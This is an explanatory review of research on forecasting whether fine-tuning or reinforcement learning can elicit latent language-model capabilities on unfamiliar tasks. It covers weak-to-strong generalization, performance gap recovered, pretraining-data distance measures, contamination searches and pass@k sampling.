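# Predicting whether latent capabilities can be elicited on tasks unlike pretraining data

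## What is being predicted and how elicitation is measured

In machine learning, elicitation is prompting or training meant to bring out an ability a model already has, rather than teach it a new one. The distinction comes from how developers build language models. They first pretrain a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts, some programming and much else along the way, but it may do little of this on request. The base version of GPT-4, for instance, wrote good text in the style of its pretraining data but did not readily follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further, on far fewer examples, to follow instructions or do one particular task.

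Suppose three base models are asked to find security holes in computer code. The first does so when asked. The second fails, but its weights already support the skill and a little training brings it out, so the capability is latent. The third lacks the skill, and training would have to teach it from scratch. Predicting whether fine-tuning will work on a new task means judging whether the ability is latent and whether the available labels are good enough to bring it out.

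### Telling latent from absent

A failed elicitation attempt does not show that a capability is absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can behave identically before training. For example, both may score at chance. The failure may be due to the prompt, the number of tries or the training method, and the score alone does not show which. Judgements that a capability is absent have also proved premature. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited previously latent capabilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

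Success is ambiguous too. If a model scores 50% before fine-tuning and 90% after, the training may have released a skill or installed one. Donoway and colleagues propose counting how much information the model had to absorb along the way. They feed it the training examples in sequence and, before each update, record its loss on the new label. That loss equals the number of bits needed to encode the label using the model's own predictions, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Once training is over they measure the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

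EDL = sum over training examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final test loss)

Excess description length (EDL) depends on how quickly a model's loss falls during training, as well as on its starting and final loss. For example, two models might both start a yes/no task at chance, which is a loss of 1 bit per label, and end at 0.2 bits. If one reaches 0.2 bits after three examples, its EDL is about 2.4 bits, while a model that improves steadily over 10,000 examples has an EDL of about 4,000 bits.

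Real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases a few bits in a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. These measurements are useful for diagnosis after training, but they cannot provide a forecast because they require the training run itself and a test set with correct answers. The tasks in *Bits That Count*, such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, are also not very different from pretraining data.

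Whether a capability counts as latent or absent also depends on how much sampling, search and training is allowed. A language model gives almost every string of words a probability above zero, so strictly speaking it could produce nearly any of them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) instead uses "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear on almost every try, some are rare but appear with enough samples, and others need a long run of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling will not reliably complete. On this account, training is elicitation when it makes accessible behaviours more frequent and creation when it enlarges the accessible set.

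A standard formula shows why large gains can still be elicitation. When training rewards good answers but penalises departures from the base model, with a weight β on the penalty, the optimum is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

If the base model gives one answer 1,000 times less often than another, the rarer answer will become the more common one once its reward exceeds the other's by more than β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. This change can look like a new skill appearing suddenly. It doesn't happen for an answer with practically no base probability. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, so the concept can't settle whether a given task falls inside it. But it does imply that a capability is latent only relative to a method and a budget, so a forecast that specifies neither is too vague to check.

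### The weak-to-strong experiment

The most widely used way of measuring elicitation numerically comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which a team at OpenAI released in December 2023 (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) and published in revised form at a conference the following year (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). If a model in the future writes a million lines of complicated code, people will not be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted, so any labels they provide for training will contain mistakes. The team wanted to know whether such labels can still bring out everything the model is able to do.

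Nobody could test this directly on models that surpass their human supervisors across the board, so the team put a small model in the human's place. For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They ran the weak supervisor on examples it had not seen and kept its predictions, mistakes included, as labels. For the language tasks they split each dataset in half for this purpose, keeping related questions in the same half.
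3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. They fine-tuned the same large model, separately, on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The strong student might learn to reproduce the weak supervisor's answers, including the errors, because it is trained to match them. If it outperforms the supervisor instead, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the research, describes the aim as eliciting latent knowledge, so the strong model doesn't need to be taught new tasks from scratch.

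In the 2023 version, Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", which is an idealisation. Fine-tuning on thousands of correct labels can teach the model new abilities as well as elicit latent ones, so the ceiling may be higher than the model's latent ability. It may also be lower if the fine-tuning method fails to elicit some of that ability. The experiment doesn't separately check which of these happened.

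### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each run by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from weak supervisor to strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

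Dividing by the gap makes very different tasks comparable, but it also magnifies noise. The PGR is 0.6 in each row below, and the last column shows what it would be if the student scored one point higher.

| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR with one more point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 78% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 78% | 79.2% | 80% | 0.60 | 1.10 |

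As the gap shrinks, errors in the other two measurements grow in the same way. The effect is noticeable even when the gap is large. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a text-classification result in which an uncertainty of 0.009 in the student's accuracy became 0.042 in PGR, which implies a gap of about 21 points. With a gap of two points, the same uncertainty would have become 0.45, making the PGR close to meaningless.

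PGR can't be interpreted when the weak supervisor outperforms the ceiling, so *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case and reports dashes instead of numbers for one pair of models on two of its four benchmarks. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy instead of PGR in its main results because differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight.

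A high PGR does not always mean a large improvement. In a side experiment on image classification by Burns and colleagues, one student gained 4.1 percentage points over its supervisor and had a PGR of 58%. A student built on a stronger vision model gained 7.6 points but had a PGR of 42%, because its ceiling was much higher. Anyone who needs a working classifier would choose the second model, so PGR is best read alongside the three raw scores.

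PGR doesn't compare weak supervision with the practical alternative of fine-tuning the strong model on a few hundred correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) restates PGR in terms of error and adds a second measure for this comparison, which divides the error of the strong model trained on the limited correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, the strong model did better with the few correct labels than with the weak ones.

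All of these measurements require correct answers. Calculating PGR requires them both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues say that such labels would be missing in the case they ultimately care about, where a model solves tasks that people cannot evaluate. A forecaster therefore cannot measure PGR on the target task, even after training, and must extrapolate from other tasks that have known answers and a large enough gap between the weak model and the ceiling. Selecting tasks this way introduces bias, because it excludes those on which large models have no clear advantage over small ones and PGR is therefore unusable.

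### What the experiment found

The 2023 experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of student and supervisor sizes, but the margin varied widely across the three families of tasks.

The 22 language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even when the supervisor was very small and the student very large. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students.

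On chess puzzles, the model had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. On this task, it fell as the student grew. Some strong students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. PGR is measured from the weak supervisor's score rather than the strong model's score before fine-tuning, so it can be positive even when training made the strong model worse.

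Reward modelling was the task family closest to real alignment practice. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues then looked for better training methods, and their most striking gain came from what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. The ordinary loss penalises the student for departing from the weak labels. They mixed in a second term that penalises it for departing from its own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

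loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with weak label + α × mismatch with own rounded answer

The weight α rose from 0 to up to 0.75 during the first fifth of training, so the student followed its supervisor's labels at the start and could increasingly depart from them later. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also relied on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes, because the rounding threshold split each batch in half, which is practical only for classification with few classes. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the method still did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

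The PGR may overstate how much of the success on language tasks came from eliciting something hidden. On seven of these tasks the team also tried prompting, and for the largest models a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of them. Those abilities were barely latent, close to the ones a model shows when asked. A forecaster should hesitate to assume that a PGR of 80% on such tasks would carry over to a task where prompting fails.

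More recent work has reached a much higher PGR on preference data, but the results still don't transfer reliably to other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic chose two small models with a substantial gap between them. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, submitting predictions to a server that held the correct labels, reached 0.97 in five days. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, in the company's production training with a much larger model. The result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's preferences properly, and they do not see a fundamental limit. Either way, a PGR describes a method on a particular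 dataset with particular models, and changing any of these can change it greatly.

### The premise behind the method

In the 2023 version, Burns and colleagues explain why weak labels might work at all. They expect a large model to come out of pretraining with good internal representations of "the alignment-relevant tasks we care about". A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input, and a good one makes the features that decide the answer easy to use. They give the example that a model able to write complicated programs should also be able to tell whether a program does what the user asked. The weak supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the many things the model can already compute is wanted, rather than teach the task, and labels with many errors might still be enough for that.

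This was an intuition, and the 2024 version adds the word "intuitively" and shortens the phrase to "the tasks we care about". Burns and colleagues hope eventually to reach tasks such as judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether code contains a backdoor. Their alignment plan explicitly assumes that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to a future model for weak labels to pick it out. The experiments did not test that assumption. Reward modelling, the tested task most like those they hope to reach, gave the poorest results, and they suggest that base models may not represent the comparison of two replies very prominently.

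*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post that shares the study's title, explains what the premise implies. If weak labels work by steering the student towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, that data must contain something close to the desired behaviour. Success on cases unlike anything in the data would need a different explanation. The post acknowledges that neural networks also have general tendencies, which come from their architecture and help them with questions no person has ever asked, but treats these as a weaker reason for confidence. Burns and colleagues had already warned that their results might be too optimistic because of pretraining leakage, where the pretraining data includes the test tasks or close relatives of them. A forecaster needs to know whether the premise still holds for a task unlike the pretraining data.

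## Measuring how far a task lies from the pretraining data

A task can be unlike the pretraining data in its inputs, its format, the rule that links inputs to answers, or the way it combines familiar parts. A forecaster should distinguish these four kinds of difference, because most distance measures detect only some of them.

### Four ways to be unfamiliar

A task with unfamiliar inputs requires the model to perform a known operation on strange text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to encode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 21% of ordinary sentences right, but only 11% after the researchers swapped in unlikely words and shuffled the result.

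An unfamiliar format puts a known problem into a notation the model has rarely seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but the best score was about 11% in five esoteric languages, which are designed to be awkward.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) includes maths problems with altered premises that change the correct answer. One example uses a new order of operations in which addition comes before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, while one with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In the order-of-operations example, the model applied the usual rule instead of the new one.

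The last kind is a new combination of familiar parts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations. The models could do every step, but they almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, even with 128 attempts at each.

The unfamiliar rule is likely to matter most for elicitation. If the model computes nothing close to the rule, weak labels can't elicit it and must teach it, despite their errors. With the other kinds of unfamiliarity, the model has more existing ability to elicit. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, retested four of the esoteric languages with models that could edit files and run code freely. GPT-5.4, which had never exceeded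 about 11% in the earlier tests, now averaged 99.7%. It often turned the task back into a familiar format by writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code. When the researchers banned this method, its score in the language Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29. Training also helped with longer combinations. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and their models improved on those with 15 to 20 as well.

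It is hard to tell how new a rule is, because a rule can be new as a whole and still consist of things the model knows. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested several models on invented language rules and found some rule-following on all but the hardest. The altered arithmetic problems also stated the new rule outright. In weak-to-strong training, the model has only the labels to infer the rule from, so a model that can follow a stated rule might still fail to infer it from noisy examples.

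### Measurements on the model

The measurement that takes the least compute is the base model's loss on the task's text, or how badly it predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word). It takes one pass over a few hundred examples and requires either the model's weights or an interface that returns token probabilities.

Loss carries some information about performance. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher, it got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. The probability of the answer generally mattered more than the probability of the input. The effect persisted in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

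Loss on the text doesn't measure how familiar the rule is. "Multiply by 9/5 and add 32" and "multiply by 7/5 and add 31" are almost the same string, but GPT-4 was much better at the first, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Many elicitation tasks also have yes/no answers, and neither word is surprising even when the rule is unfamiliar. A forecaster could instead measure the loss on the correct answer given the question, but this requires correct labels and amounts to testing whether the model can already do the task.

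A model's loss on general text differs from its loss on the task's own text, and is a limited guide. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining). How well a linear probe could read the concept from a checkpoint's activations predicted weak-to-strong performance better than the checkpoint's general loss did. The paper did not test loss on the task's own text.

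Another method, which takes slightly more work, is to train a classifier to distinguish the model's activations on task inputs from its activations on pretraining text. If the classifier's accuracy on new examples is close to 50%, the model represents the two similarly. If it is close to 100%, something about the task inputs differs from the pretraining text. Domain-adaptation theory turns this accuracy into a formal distance. The method requires the model's weights and a sample of the pretraining text, or a plausible substitute such as ordinary web pages.

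The classifier may distinguish a task from pretraining data by a trivial feature. Questions that all begin with the same instruction, for example, are easy to tell from web pages even if the model can answer them easily. One remedy is to repeat the test on a task that has the same layout and that the model is known to do well, then check whether the target task scores higher. A deeper problem is that the classifier isn't given the answers. Suppose one task is to judge whether a program will run without errors and another is to judge whether it contains a backdoor. If both use the same programs and nearly the same prompt, the classifier will give them nearly the same distance, however different the two skills are.

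### Measurements on the corpus

Counting how often relevant terms occur requires access to the pretraining data or to a searchable index of it. The idea goes back to *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), which related accuracy on arithmetic questions to how often the numbers in them appeared in the corpus. Models were more accurate on the same arithmetic when the numbers were frequent. The paper proposes the difference in accuracy between frequent and rare terms as a measure of how much a model relies on its pretraining data, but adds that a difference of zero would probably not show that the model is reasoning.

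Frequency does not help a model that is too small to learn the task. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models with public training data, reports that versions under 1 billion parameters did badly at arithmetic throughout training, however often the numbers occurred. Frequency can also produce right answers for the wrong reason. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 1B at first uses how often each name occurs to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger.

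Checking only whether the corpus contains the task's words is nearly useless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on 60 billion tokens from three different corpora and tested on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The third column below shows the average number of bits needed to encode a word of the test using the corpus's word frequencies. A lower number means a closer match.

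| Corpus | Test vocabulary seen | Bits per word | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 99.99% | 11.19 | 73.7% |
| DCLM | 99.99% | 11.55 | 70.2% |
| C4 | 99.98% | 11.65 | 60.8% |

The corpora have the same order by bits as by score, but not by vocabulary coverage. However, there are only three corpora, and the sizes of the gaps don't match. Accuracy drops a lot from DCLM to C4, though the two differ by only a tenth of a bit. FineWeb-Edu's text was also selected for its educational value, so the quality of the writing could explain part of its lead.

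Counting procedures would be more useful than counting words, but it is harder because the same task can appear in many surface forms, and no simple search will find them all (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026, *Why Larger Models Learn More*). A language model can read the passages instead. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn to associate categories with features, samples 4,000 excerpts for each category-feature pair and has a language model classify how each excerpt expresses the association. Human checkers agreed with the model's classifications 83% of the time.

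The measurement that takes the most computation is a search for the test items themselves, including paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3, whose training data is public, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They converted 260 gigabytes of its training text into vectors that represent meaning, which took about two days on eight high-end processors. For each test item, they then retrieved the closest passages and had a language model judge whether solving the problem in the passage would be enough to solve the test item.

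They found such a match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competitive programming problems from the site CodeForces. String matching catches few of these. Of the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data, the best one caught 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all of them combined caught 11%. The combined filters caught 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

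The search also undercounts matches in the training data. It covered all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data, and the judge overlooked 30% of the CodeForces matches in which the passage posed a more general problem than the test item. A forecaster working with a base model should count only the pretraining matches, since the base model never saw the rest.

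Even a thorough search of the pretraining data for test items may miss the documents that most influence a model's answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimates how much each of 5 million pretraining documents contributed to the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if a document carried more or less weight in training. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, compared with 7.4% and 0% of reasoning questions.

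The influential documents did contain methods. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions about the slope of a line in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A forecaster should therefore search for worked examples of the procedure as well as the test questions. The evidence covers only simple mathematics that the models already did well. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues could have missed rare documents that were more influential.

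Pretraining data may help with a task it does not resemble. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that first training a model on abstract, rule-generated data improved its later performance on ordinary language, code and informal mathematics. A search for text similar to those tasks would not have identified that data as relevant.

### When the corpus is closed

Most leading developers don't publish their pretraining data, which rules out corpus searches for the models people most want to forecast. *LECAT* describes Pythia and Olmo 3 as among the few model families whose base models, checkpoints and data are all public. The Pythia models it analyses range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a main pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

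Searching open data can provide much stronger evidence that a task is familiar than that it is new. If a procedure is common in Olmo's data, it is probably also in larger collections that draw on the same public web. But a procedure missing from Olmo's data could still be in a closed corpus, which may include licensed material, synthetic text or many more rephrasings. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the largest corpora to contain more matches than they found.

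Public proxies are another option, but they can mislead. Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare their programming languages are from the number of GitHub projects tagged with each: 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 125 for Whitespace. Whitespace should be harder than Brainfuck by this measure, but when Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools, it solved every Whitespace problem and 15% of the Brainfuck ones.

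Open models are also useful for studying how familiarity affects performance, since researchers can control what goes into their training data. This is probably a better use of them than guessing what is in someone else's corpus.

### How well pretraining content predicts performance

McCoy and colleagues ran an unusually clean test with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, because the same procedure decodes every shift. The most common shifts in the web corpus C4 are 1, 3 and 13 places. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of these three and under 3% for every other shift. It scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 2% on a shift of 2. The researchers saw the same pattern with versions of Pig Latin, a children's word game, that differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. They found 68 mentions of the most common version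 and none of the rarest in the Pile, a large text collection, and GPT-4's accuracy at writing the versions ranged from 42% down to 23%.

These gaps had largely closed in the 2024 follow-up, where o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. A difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the same letter. On one task, o1 scored nearly perfectly on both versions but generated far more text before answering the rare one. Distance from the pretraining data may therefore lengthen a model's reasoning before it reduces accuracy, and a forecast based on an older model's failures can quickly become outdated.

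All of these are correlations. Huang and colleagues tested causation by adding invented tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare pairs of arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. They varied its frequency from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches, and tested the models on pairs they had not seen. Models learned the most frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In small models, updates from common tasks kept overwriting what the model had learned from the last example of a rare task.

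Whether a frequency counts as "rare" therefore depends on the model. This is mildly encouraging for elicitation, because a large model may have learned a rare skill that its weak supervisor did not. However, the invented tasks were very simple, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the forecaster's question because they varied pretraining exposure and then trained the model further. They used word problems in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw many problems in one setting and a varying number of simple two-step problems in another. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The skills did not transfer to the second setting with 0% or 0.1% exposure to it, but with 1% they transferred even to problems with 20 steps.

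The 1% threshold is unlikely to carry over, although a sharp threshold would make forecasting much easier. The models had only 100 million parameters, and 1% of a modern corpus would be tens of billions of tokens, far more than most real procedures get. The training also used reliable rewards, and a model trained on a weak supervisor's labels might need more prior exposure because it would have to rely more on what it already knew. A safer conclusion is that a little exposure to the basic steps can matter much more than exposure to the full task.

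### Three kinds of overlap

Papers on weak-to-strong generalization often attribute success or failure to "overlap", but use the word to mean three different things. Suppose a weak model labels programs by whether they contain a backdoor, and it relies on suspicious function names. The strong model can also follow what a program does with a user's password.

- Task-pretraining overlap is the degree to which the features that decide the answer are already prominent in the strong model's representation. Here, it is high if password handling stands out in the model's activations before any fine-tuning.
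- Weak-strong overlap is the degree to which the two models' representations capture the same features. It is high if the strong model also attends mainly to function names, in which case it has little to add and can easily copy its supervisor's mistakes.
- Overlap between easy and hard features is a property of the dataset. It is high if many of the programs with suspicious names also misuse passwords. The weak model labels those programs correctly, and the strong model can learn from them that password handling matters, then apply this to programs with innocent names.

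The task-pretraining overlap, the weak-strong overlap and the dataset can each change while the others stay fixed. More pretraining on code could raise the task-pretraining overlap. Replacing the weak supervisor changes the weak-strong overlap but not the strong model's representation. Adding programs that contain both warning signs changes only the dataset.

Yao and colleagues give task-pretraining overlap a precise form in a simplified mathematical model. They treat pretraining as finding the main direction of variation in the data, v, and the task as depending on another direction, v*. With both directions scaled to length 1, the overlap is

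ρ = |v · v*|

ρ is 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. In the simulations, the strong student outperformed its supervisor only when ρ was above a threshold. A language model has many important directions rather than one, so nobody can simply look up its ρ for a new task.

The corpus and loss measurements assess only task-pretraining overlap, and they do so indirectly, because a procedure can be common in the data without being prominent in the representation. They do not measure whether the supervisor and student share blind spots, or whether the training set contains the examples the student needs to learn more than its supervisor knows. A task could therefore look familiar by every measure of distance and still be a poor candidate for weak supervision.

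## Sampling the base model to see whether correct answers occur at all

Sampling the base model's answers is a more direct test for a latent capability than measuring the task's distance from the pretraining data. A forecaster asks the model the same question many times and checks whether any answer is right. This requires known correct answers or a program that can check the model's answers, so on a new task it may be possible only for a small sample of questions.

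### Pass@k

Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p of a correct answer on each attempt is 0.002, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts is about 86%. A test with one attempt per question would make the model appear to lack the ability.

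Rare successes matter because reinforcement learning can amplify them. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. As p rises, training has more correct answers to reward. Progress can be slow at first, because with eight attempts per question and p = 0.002, the chance of seeing any success is only 1.6%. GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question, so eight failures provide no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding small hints from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for the model, and reports that the model could then solve a wider range of problems. Because the hints add outside information, some of that gain may come from the teacher rather than from abilities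 the model already had.

After 1,000 failures in a row, the forecaster can conclude that p is probably below 0.003, but not that it is zero. If p were 0.003, a run of 1,000 failures would still happen about 5% of the time.

An average p can also be misleading. A value of 0.002 could mean that the model solves every question once in 500 tries on average, or that it always solves one question in 500 and never solves the rest. After 1,000 attempts at each question, it would have solved about 86% of them in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each question and then average the results.

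### Lucky guesses

Guessing can produce a high pass@k on tasks with short answers. Ten random guesses at a yes/no question will include the right answer 99.9% of the time. This makes pass@k nearly useless for yes/no tasks like those in the original weak-to-strong experiment, unless the forecaster also checks the reasoning.

Longer answers do less to rule out lucky guesses than one might expect. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random from that range would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

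Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they inspected. On the 2024 AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for 5 of 6.

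Even reading the solutions isn't foolproof. One of the AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It subtracts the second total from the first, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. The method was sound, so this was hardly a pure guess, but the correct answer still depended partly on luck. Code is easier to judge, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

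### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more likely?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 families to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images, mostly starting from models that already followed instructions.

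The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's scores on held-out competition mathematics problems changed during training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
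| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model also solved few problems that the base model could not. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose some of them. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

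The loss of solutions may result from how long the training lasts and which problems it uses. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and three of them matched or very slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why further training can do harm. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it continues to narrow the range of answers the model gives. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

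They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolved. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. It is more persuasive that pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, where the only signal is a penalty for wrong answers. An overall fall in pass@k can therefore hide real gains, so it is worth also reporting which problems a model could solve before training but not after, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does.

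The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. Almost nothing would qualify by that standard, so it is more useful to forecast whether training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve in a practical number of attempts.

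### Building new procedures from familiar steps

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, at least when the base model already knows the individual steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in its training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect, and neither did reinforcement learning on the individual functions. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative results on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills hold only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k.

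Zhang and colleagues' word-problem experiments support this explanation. On problems of a length the models had seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on problems that were much too hard worked less well. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts. Mathematics and coding benchmarks are mostly like the problems of familiar length, because the pretraining data covers them heavily.

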